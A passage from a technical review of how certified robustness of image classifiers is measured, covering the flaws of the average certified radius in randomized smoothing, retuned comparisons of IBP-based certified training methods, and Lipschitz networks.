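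Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with a far more useful one on a dataset with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The useful classifier gets every image right, with p_A = 0.9. At N = 50, the constant classifier's lower bound is 0.001^(1/50) = 0.871, which gives a radius of 1.13 on half the images and zero on the rest, so its ACR is 0.565. The useful classifier labels 45 of the 50 copies correctly, which gives a lower bound of about 0.707 and a radius of 0.544 on every image, so its ACR is also 0.544. The table repeats the calculation for larger N, and its last row applies the same formulas to the conventional budget.

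| Copies per image (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ACR ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice as N increases, although neither classifier changes. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at every N above 200, despite being wrong on half the images. This matters because a developer may choose a training method by its ACR at N = 100,000 and then run the model with a much smaller N.

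The theorem about arbitrarily large scores is less of a practical threat. A constant classifier gets only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images right, so at σ = 1 and the usual N its ACR is 0.38, worse than any serious method. To beat 0.844, the best CIFAR-10 score in the critique, it would need more than 10¹⁷ copies of each image. Raising σ to 2.5 would bring its ACR to 0.95 without more copies, but papers normally compare ACRs at the same σ.

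### Easy images and hard images

The second argument applies to real classifiers at the usual N. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's certified radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the ACR as turning a misclassified image into a correct one with p_A = 0.76. This happens because the radius formula gets steeper as p_A rises above 0.5. A small increase in p_A adds about 2.5σ times its size to the radius at p_A = 0.5, 38σ times its size at 0.99, and 300σ times its size at 0.999.

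The extra radius is a real gain, since an attacker does have to change the easy image more. But enlarging an already large guarantee may not be worth as much as classifying another image correctly. Sun and colleagues claim only that raising p_A on easy images increases the average certified radius more than raising it on hard ones, and they note that it may not be any easier to do.

An image adds nothing to the ACR until p_A for its correct label passes 0.5. A training method that raised this probability from 0.05 to 0.45 on a thousand images would not change the ACR.

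This second effect is partly due to the customary formula, which assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival label. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that a formula that also uses the runner-up's share can certify images whose correct label gets less than half the votes. If the correct label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)), or about 0.36σ. With this formula, the tester needs confidence bounds for several labels at once and must divide the permitted risk α among them. Delattre and colleagues found that earlier work had divided it wrongly, so those certificates could fail more often than α allows.

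### Did selection by ACR change the methods?

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized the model and claimed the state of the art. Eight of these ten reported ACR, and seven of those eight made the claim without showing higher certified accuracy at every radius. The two that did not report ACR both improved at every radius. This doesn't show that avoiding ACR leads to better research, because a summary number is less necessary when a paper has gains at every radius.

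They then looked at how p_A is distributed over the CIFAR-10 test images. At each σ, the newer methods produce more images with p_A close to 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more with p_A close to 0. As a result, Gaussian training has the highest accuracy at radius 0, and the newer methods overtake it only at larger radii.

Training gradients show a similar shift. The size of an image's gradient indicates how strongly the image influences updates to the network's weights. At σ = 0.5, easy images (p_A above 0.5) had gradients 0.45 times as large as hard ones under Gaussian training, as expected, since a network has little left to correct on images it already gets right. The ratio was 0.78 for a method called Consistency, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which also had the highest ACR of the five.

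This fits the idea that researchers kept whatever raised ACR, but it doesn't prove it. CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently by design, so an unusual ratio is expected. The ratio also doesn't always rise with ACR, since Consistency has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio. SmoothAdv dates from 2019, a year before ACR came into use, so selection by ACR can't fully explain the shift towards easy images. Selection by ACR may still have affected which SmoothAdv models researchers compared against, since Zhai and colleagues chose the model with the highest ACR at each σ from hundreds of released models.

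### Raising ACR on purpose

A more direct test is to neglect hard images deliberately and see what happens to the score. Sun and colleagues took ordinary Gaussian training and made three changes:

1. Partway through training, they discarded every training image with p_A below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
2. Every ten epochs (passes through the training data), they estimated each remaining image's certified radius and showed the network images with large radii more often.
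3. When the network labelled a noisy copy correctly, they altered the direction of the noise, keeping its length the same, to look for noise that would fool the network. This gives training something to correct even on images with p_A close to 1.

The table compares this recipe, listed as "easy-image training", with plain Gaussian training and CAT-RS, the strongest published method in the comparison. The last column gives certified accuracy at the largest tested radius that each σ can certify.

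| σ | Method | ACR | Accuracy at radius 0 | Accuracy at a large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3% | 32.4% (radius 0.75) |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.25 | Easy-image training | 0.564 | 76.6% | 48.3% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 4.8% (radius 1.75) |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | Easy-image training | 0.760 | 59.3% | 23.0% |
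| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 2.3% (radius 2.5) |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| 1.0 | Easy-image training | 0.844 | 42.0% | 16.1% |

At σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.562 to 0.760, while accuracy at radius 0 fell by more than nine points. Of the recipe's three records, only the one at σ = 1.0 has a clear lead. Over three repeated runs, the recipe averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5. But a tie is enough to support the argument that a deliberately lopsided recipe can match the ACR reached through years of method development.

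On ImageNet, the recipe without its second step scored slightly below the best published results. It achieved 94.6% of their gain in ACR over Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 96.5% at σ = 0.5 and 85.2% at σ = 1.0.

At σ = 0.5, the first two steps, discarding hard images and showing easy ones more often, raised ACR to 0.672 and left accuracy at radius 0 at 68.5%, almost the same as with Gaussian training. Accuracy fell sharply only when the third step was added. The pattern was the same at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 1.0 discarding hard images alone lowered accuracy by nearly five points. Discarding them did little harm by itself at the two lower noise levels, perhaps because the network could not have learned most of them under that much noise anyway.

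### What the newer methods did improve

The last column of the table shows that the newer methods raised certified accuracy at large radii, often several times over, and these are genuine guarantees. Sun and colleagues grant this, writing that "the field has indeed made progress over the years". They object that the newer methods do worse on hard images and that ACR hides this. They give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns certain faces.

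They propose two replacements. When N and α are fixed, they recommend that papers report the best certified accuracy at any σ for each radius. A user who needs a radius of 0.25 would never choose a model trained with σ = 1.0, so a comparison at that σ and radius has little practical meaning. Applying the rule to their own CIFAR-10 results for the three noise levels gives the following:

| Radius | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Easy-image training |
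|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% | 20.6% |

Gaussian training has the highest certified accuracy only at radius 0. Both other methods do better from radius 0.25 upwards, with a lead of about 15 points at radius 1.0. Much of the apparent harm at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 disappears when users can choose σ to suit the radius they need. This weakens the suggestion that the gains in ACR did not reflect better robustness, but it does not weaken the case against using ACR to rank methods.

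The recipe that deliberately neglects hard images also scores highest at every radius except 0, so the first replacement penalizes this neglect only if readers look at the smallest radii. That is reasonable for someone who needs a guarantee at radius 1.0, because an image that the network can barely classify under noise would not get one anyway. It is a problem for the face recognition system, whose developer would need accuracy broken down by class or by person.

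The second replacement is the full distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. One model is better than another at the same σ if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A above the threshold. Its certified accuracy is then higher at every radius, and this should hold for other values of N and α. At σ = 0.5, for example, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix in this sense. Its certified accuracy is higher at radius 0 (62.3% against 60.6%), radius 1.0 (38.5% against 37.6%), radius 1.75 (20.6% against 20.5%), and the radii in between.

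For many pairs of classifiers, neither is better at every threshold. In the two-class example, the constant classifier certifies half the images at every threshold, while the other certifies all of them up to 0.9 and none beyond that. The distribution of radii shows where each one is better. Similarly, easy-image training at σ = 0.5 certifies the fewest images of any method at thresholds below 0.75 and the most at high thresholds.

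Reporting the distribution of p_A requires no extra testing, because the tester already has to estimate p_A for every image. A user can then work out certified accuracy for fewer noisy copies per image without running the model again. For example, with σ = 1.0, N = 100 and α = 0.01, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81. For easy-image training, 31.6% of the test images meet that threshold, compared with 36.5% certified at that radius with the full 100,000 copies.

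Both replacements bring back the problem that Zhai and colleagues wanted to avoid. When two curves cross, neither is higher at every radius, so someone has to decide which radii matter, as when choosing a trade-off on a Pareto front.

### Noise that depends on the image

Sun and colleagues also recommend varying σ rather than fixing it in advance. An image far from any other class can tolerate heavy noise and get a large certified radius, while one close to a boundary needs light noise to be certified at all. A classifier that picked the right σ for each image would give the first a large radius and still certify the second.

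Four papers tried this in 2020 and 2021. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, concluded that three of them claimed mathematically invalid certificates. The three methods searched for the σ that gave the largest radius for each test image, then applied the usual formula. But the formula's proof assumes that the smoothed classifier uses the same σ on the original image and the attacked one. A classifier that picks σ separately for each input may use a different σ on the attacked image.

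With 3,072 input values, even a small difference in σ can rule out a certificate. The total length of the noise hardly varies from one copy to the next. It is nearly always between 26.6 and 28.8 at σ = 0.5, and between 24.0 and 25.9 at σ = 0.45. The two sets of noisy copies therefore barely overlap even when they surround the same image, so a base classifier could label almost all of one set "dog" and almost all of the other "cat". The votes at one σ then can't be used to bound the votes at the other. Súkeník and colleagues calculated that for a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, no certificate from the standard argument can cover a point whose σ is below 95.3% of the original image's, however close the point is.

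They also give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and 0 everywhere else. At a point 50 units from the origin, more noise keeps increasing the computed radius, so a search for the best σ eventually certifies the output 0 within a radius well over 50. That ball contains the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from a small σ keeps it small, and the smoothed classifier outputs 1, so the certificate is false.

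One of the three groups, Alfarra and co-workers, acknowledged the problem in a later version and proposed a fix. The system would store the ball it had certified around each earlier test image, give any new image inside that ball the same label, and shrink new balls that overlapped old ones. This prevents contradictions within one session, but the answers now depend on the order in which images arrive, and two phones running the same classifier could issue contradictory certificates.

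With such a memory, the formula for the radius is no longer needed. Súkeník and colleagues point out that one could assign a radius of 4 or 5 to every CIFAR-10 test image, because the 10,000 images are far enough apart that balls of this size would not overlap. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy would then have an ACR of at least 3.6, more than four times the best score in the table above. It would be no more robust than before, and no comparison on the CIFAR-10 test set would reveal this.

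They built a valid version in which σ changes very slowly across image space. It beat constant noise for small σ but generally did worse for larger σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that a less restrictive condition is enough, because the usual certificate holds as long as σ is constant within the certified ball. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list, and its own certificate gives the distance over which that choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half of the permitted risk α. Classifying an image takes about 60% more computation with this method. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy exceeded that of earlier input-dependent methods by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

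### Reporting since the critique

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which shares three researchers with the critique of ACR, unsurprisingly reports its gains at each radius. Other researchers have only partly changed how they report results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still claims a state-of-the-art ACR, 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0, but also lists certified accuracy at separate radii, including for CIFAR-10.

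*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy at six radii under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input. At the largest radius, 3.0, it reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. It also changes how the certificate is calculated, by estimating the effect of the noise as if the network were locally linear. A table of accuracies by radius can't show how much of the gain comes from a more robust network and how much from the new calculation.

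*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports the median radius and the share of images certified beyond 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Pushing easy images from 0.99 to 0.999 doesn't usually move the median, so it avoids the main fault of ACR. However, the median is zero for any model that certifies fewer than half of the images. That would include CAT-RS and easy-image training at σ = 1.0, whatever radii they achieve on the images they do certify.

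## Certified training: how much of the reported progress survives fair tuning

Papers on certified training mostly report certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which is a valid lower bound on robust accuracy and doesn't have the faults of ACR. The problem was that researchers tuned each new method carefully but compared it with scores copied from older papers, whose methods might have done better with equally careful tuning. Fixing this requires retuning the older methods, not a new metric, and two groups have now done it.

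### Interval bound propagation

Most certified training builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value with the range of values an attacker could change it to and computes the resulting range at every layer.

A toy network classifies images that have only two values, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then sets any negative result to zero, an operation called a ReLU. The network outputs "dog" if the margin m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 is positive and "cat" otherwise. For the image (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3, so the output is "dog".

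If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. IBP adds and subtracts the ends of these ranges to get h₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. Its lower bound on the margin is then 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this is negative, IBP can't certify the image.

The image is still safe. Neither hidden value goes below zero, so the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP combined the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, but no image has both values of x₁.

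A network with a single hidden value, 2x₂, would give the same margin on every image in this ball, and IBP's range for it would be exactly 0.1 to 0.5. How much IBP can prove therefore depends on how a network computes its answer as well as on the answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training can push a network towards weights for which the bound is tight. For each training image, they took the lowest score the correct label could get and the highest score every other label could get, and applied the usual classification loss to those scores. They mixed this with the loss on the unaltered image:

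L = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_IBP

Training began with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then lowered κ to 0.5 and gradually raised the radius to its target. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two passes through the network, far less than competing methods required. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose from 21.78% to 32.04%.

Certified training lowers clean accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) measured the loss in *CTBENCH* on CNN7, the seven-layer network that most of this research uses. Ordinary training reached 91.27% clean accuracy, while IBP training reached 67.49% for a radius of 2/255 and 48.51% for 8/255.

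Adversarial training at 2/255 gave 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The IBP network had 55.99% certified accuracy and 56.10% accuracy under attack, so its robust accuracy is known to within 11 test images. That is probably about 16 points below the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy.

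### What the later methods change in the loss

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and then bounds the final margins with linear functions of the input. In the toy network, x₁ would cancel out in the linear functions, and the lower limit would be 0.1 instead of −0.1. The loss uses a weighted average of the linear and IBP limits, which is still a valid bound on the worst case. The linear limit has weight β, and training can start with β = 1 and reduce it as the radius grows.

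SABR (Müller et al., 2023) shrinks the region instead. It first attacks the image, then runs IBP on a small box around the resulting adversarial example. In the toy network, (0.6, 0.3) is an image with the lowest margin. A box a tenth as wide as the full one, placed next to that image and inside the ball, gives a lower limit of 0.08 on the margin, close to the true minimum of 0.1. The loss no longer covers the whole ball, so a network can have a low loss and still have adversarial examples outside the box.

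MTL-IBP, published by De Palma and co-workers in 2024, leaves both the bound and the region alone and adds the loss from adversarial training:

L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. In CTBench, the best α on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 but 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's best box was a tenth of the full width at 2/255 and seven tenths at 8/255. Both methods are therefore much closer to plain IBP at 8/255, which gives less reason to expect a big improvement over IBP at that radius.

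The SABR and MTL-IBP losses don't bound the true worst case, but this doesn't affect the certificates, which come from the verifier after training.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

Networks trained on tighter bounds have mostly had lower certified accuracy than networks trained on IBP, the loosest bound in common use. This is unexpected, because a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss and so should be better to train on.

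One reason is that the network's weights adapt to the bound used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 8/255. IBP then certified 26.66% of the test images, while CROWN, a linear bound that is usually much tighter, certified only 17.32% on the same network.

Optimisation is the other part of the explanation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites work in which Jovanović and co-workers found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. A small change in a weight can make such a bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. IBP's bounds change smoothly. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that purely linear bounds constrain the network too much. When they raised the radius while training a small network on handwritten digits, the size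 of one layer's weights stayed flat and then fell, and the error rate climbed.

IBP also constrains the weights, and loosening that constraint helped SABR and MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues used a local linear approximation of each network to measure how close its IBP bounds were to the best possible ones. At 2/255, the networks with the loosest IBP bounds always had the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, there was no clear relation.

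### Unequal verifiers

A network with loose IBP bounds needs a stronger verifier. The usual one is branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, such as whether a hidden value is positive or zero, and bounds each case separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an adversarial example, or run out of time. If it runs out of time, the image counts as uncertified, so a short time limit can lower the score but cannot raise it.

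Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same networks at 2/255.

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The ranking under the verifier that uses the least compute is the reverse of the ranking under the one that uses the most. All twelve certified scores are valid lower bounds, but methods can be compared only within a column, where the verifier is the same. Papers did not always compare them this way. Kaulen and colleagues list the published IBP result of 52.85% as coming from a low-compute verifier and SABR's 62.84% as coming from a complete one. In the table, switching the verifier from IBP to branch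 and bound raises the IBP network's score by 1.8 points.

The choice among strong verifiers makes little difference. When Mao and colleagues ran two branch-and-bound systems on the same networks, their results differed on 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

### CTBench

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one codebase, with one architecture, one verifier, a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image and a systematic search for good settings. They say that earlier papers quoted old scores because rerunning the methods took too much compute, tuned only enough to beat the baselines, and published the best of three training runs.

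Merging the code revealed two errors in how published implementations handled batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. Neither error could be found from the papers alone. Some code split each batch into parts to save memory and then used the statistics of one part instead of the whole batch. Some also changed the statistics partway through a training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss came from slightly different networks and could not be combined properly.

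| Radius | Method | Clean, published | Clean, CTBench | Certified, published | Certified, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 67.60% | 53.97% | 57.11% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% | 77.86% | 62.84% | 63.61% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 48.51% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 48.25% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
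| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% | 52.71% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 54.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 10.4 points. In CTBench the lead is 8.4 points, about four fifths as large. Mao and colleagues also trained each method from three random starts, and the averages differ by 8.7 points, many times the variation between runs.

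At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 images. The averages over three runs were 35.23% for MTL-IBP and 34.99% for IBP, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28, so these runs don't show which method is better. Even the published lead of 0.47 points was weak evidence, because picking the best of three runs raises a score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, or about a quarter of a point for IBP.

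At 8/255, MTL-IBP did keep an advantage over IBP in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. Its lead grew from 4.4 points in the published results to 5.8 in CTBench. The two methods had almost the same certified accuracy, so that measure alone would show almost no progress at this radius from six years of work.

The improvement in the old methods is hard to divide between tuning and the corrected code. On handwritten digits, IBP with its published settings scored 93.18% in the new code, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. On a smaller network, with settings carried over from CNN7, the new code scored 11 points higher than older code for IBP and one point higher for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues don't think the two effects can be cleanly separated, because the corrections also made new settings available to tune.

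### Comparing whole trade-offs

CTBench still reports one setting per method. Mao and colleagues say they aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated gains in clean accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues object that this tunes every method to one trade-off. In the table above, CROWN-IBP gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy, so it isn't clear that the CTBench version is better.

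They propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. Here are six of the settings they found at 2/255, three from each method's front.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR 1 | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| SABR 2 | 81.96% | 64.11% |
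| MTL-IBP 1 | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| SABR 3 | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| MTL-IBP 2 | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| MTL-IBP 3 | 79.10% | 64.61% |

SABR 2 beats MTL-IBP 1 on both scores, so MTL-IBP 1 is not on the joint front of the two methods. The other five are, because each step down the table trades some clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that compared SABR 1 with MTL-IBP 2 would report a 4.5-point lead in certified accuracy for MTL-IBP. Using SABR 2 instead of SABR 1 would cut that lead to 0.4 points and put SABR ahead by 2.1 points in clean accuracy.

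Kaulen and colleagues found the fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict both scores from the settings tried so far and choose a promising setting to try next. Each method got three runs of 100 trials on each benchmark, with the same budget and broad ranges for every setting, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, κ, β, α and the size of SABR's box. Running branch and bound on 300 networks would have taken far too much computation, so they scored networks with faster verifiers during the search and used branch and bound only for the settings on the resulting front. As in CTBench, they tuned on the test images, which inflates every method's scores.

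Older methods gained the most at 2/255. CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, up from 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBench. IBP matched its CTBench certified accuracy of 55.99%, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher.

This changes the estimate of progress since 2019. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy was 9.3 points in the published figures, 7.3 in CTBench and 3.7 between the settings with the highest certified accuracy on the new fronts, but its lead over plain IBP stayed at 8.6 points. More than half of the apparent advance on CROWN-IBP came from comparing MTL-IBP with a version of CROWN-IBP that was poorly tuned or lacked later improvements to the architecture, starting weights and verifier.

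CTBench had also put CROWN-IBP at an unintended disadvantage. It used a faster variant, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the slower original generally did better on CIFAR-10. In addition, CTBench's search never gave the clean loss more than 30% of the weight, and the settings it chose for IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 gave the clean loss no weight. The CROWN-IBP setting that reached 60.94% ended training with more than 60% of the weight on clean loss. Gowal and colleagues had used 50% in 2018, but later work dropped this part of their method.

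At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. IBP and CROWN-IBP supply the points at its high-clean-accuracy end. CROWN-IBP, for instance, reached 61.43% clean and 28.72% certified accuracy, compared with 59.12% and 28.68% for SABR. MTL-IBP and SABR do better where certified accuracy is higher. MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy was 35.74% and IBP's was 35.35%, a difference smaller than the half point Kaulen and colleagues require to call a result significant.

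MTL-IBP's remaining advantage over IBP in clean accuracy at 8/255 also shrank, from 5.8 points in CTBench to 3.2. At about 35.3% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP had 54.18% clean accuracy and IBP had 50.98%.

Kaulen and colleagues describe SABR and MTL-IBP as complementary at 2/255, with SABR better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. The evidence for SABR's advantage is good, but MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 64.61% against SABR's 64.49%, a difference of 12 images that is well within their own margin of error.

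Their fronts have other weaknesses. The search trained each setting only once, so a lucky run could put a mediocre setting on the front. When they retrained the settings from three random starts, some dominated others, which can't happen on a true front. The fast verifiers used in the search may also have misdirected it for MTL-IBP. Across the ten MTL-IBP settings that they fully verified at 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under fast and full verification was only 0.33, compared with 0.85 for CROWN-IBP. The correlation would be low anyway among settings with such similar scores, but the search may still have missed better ones. If it did, MTL-IBP's true lead over CROWN-IBP is larger than 3.7 points.

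Their results suggest that tuning explains CTBench's gains better than corrected code does. They kept the older ways of handling batch normalization and still matched or beat most of CTBench's scores. When they retrained models with published settings in their own codebase, the results were mostly close to the originals.

### The cost of verification

Researchers keep copying baselines because certifying a network can take much longer than training it. In CTBench, training MTL-IBP at 2/255 took about 10 hours on a single GPU, and certifying the test set took about 75 hours. Most of that time probably went on the 328 images that the verifier could neither certify nor find an adversarial example for, each of which can take up to 1,000 seconds. Running five old methods at several settings each, to compare them with a new one, would take months of computation.

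Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 and 1,585 hours verifying the SABR settings. They found that a limit of 100 seconds per image would have reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours. Somewhat fewer images would have been certified for every method, but the fronts on CIFAR-10 would have consisted of nearly the same settings. Cutting the number of trials in the search did more damage, so they advise cutting verification time first.

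They also want the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of certifying a few more images with ever longer time limits. That would help anyone who has to certify a network in practice, but it would also change which training method wins. With the verifier that uses the least compute in the table of verifiers above, plain IBP wins and MTL-IBP certifies almost nothing.

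The opposite approach is to build faster verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 60 test problems that Kaulen drew from six MTL-IBP networks. They range from problems that take under ten seconds to problems that earlier attempts could not finish. The description calls complete verification a major bottleneck for the field, since better training is of limited use if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

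### Have comparisons improved?

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which uses IBP and also trains a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. De Palma trained CC-Dist and its direct predecessor, CC-IBP, six times each with the same code and reported 95% confidence intervals. At 2/255, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, and the intervals don't overlap. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by one point, but certified accuracy was 35.05% for CC-Dist and 34.89% for CC-IBP, with intervals of about half a point on either side.

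This is good evidence that imitation helps at the smaller radius when everything else stays the same. It is weaker evidence of an advance on the state of the art, because SABR, a 2023 method, reached 81.96% and 64.11% after the search by Kaulen and colleagues. Neither result is better on both figures. The comparison somewhat favours SABR, since its figures come from the best of 300 trials and De Palma's are averages.

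Melis and colleagues introduced AD-CERT in June 2026. It trains a network to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. They report 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. They built AD-CERT on CTBench's code and compared it mostly with CTBench's scores, using one setting per method. In that comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 0.67 points higher than MTL-IBP's. The lead falls to 0.47 points against the MTL-IBP setting with the highest certified accuracy on the Pareto front.

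Their comparison of AD-CERT with CC-Dist shows how much the result depends on who does the tuning. CC-Dist's published certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.60%, half a point behind AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues reran it with AD-CERT's settings and teacher and got 59.80%, and their abstract cites the resulting gap of 5.40 points. Both methods used the same settings, but those settings had been chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, so most of the 5.40 points must come from the changed setup. Melis and colleagues print both figures and concede that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

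AD-CERT scored 35.60% in the same rerun at 8/255, down from 35.84% in the main comparison. This 0.24-point difference gives an idea of the noise, and it is three-quarters the size of AD-CERT's 0.32-point lead over CC-Dist's published score.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255, where methods that train with IBP have been within about a point of one another since 2021. The radius itself doesn't impose that limit, because SortNet, a Lipschitz network that Melis and colleagues list in the same comparison, has 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, the latter 4.55 points higher than AD-CERT's.

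## Lipschitz networks: how the chosen radius and extra data decide the ranking

Lipschitz networks such as SortNet can certify a prediction in one pass through the network, without a separate verifier, so differences between verifiers can't distort comparisons. Most Lipschitz networks target the ℓ2 norm, and researchers compare them at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The ranking changes with the radius, and the number of training images affects scores more than most design changes do.

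### From a gap in scores to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its list of class scores never moves more than L times as far as its input does. Let M be the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. No change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

R = M / (√2·L)

can alter the label. The √2 appears because an attacker can work on both scores at once. If the scores move a total distance D, the most damaging move takes D/√2 off the top score and adds D/√2 to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by √2·D. Moving the scores that far takes a change to the image of at least D/L.

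Suppose L is 1 and the network scores an image 1.2 for "dog", 0.7 for "cat" and lower for every other class. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 90/255. The image counts as certified at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255. If L were 2, the same scores would give a radius of only about 45/255. With L = 1, the three conventional radii require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

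A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary network starts with a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 at L = 1.

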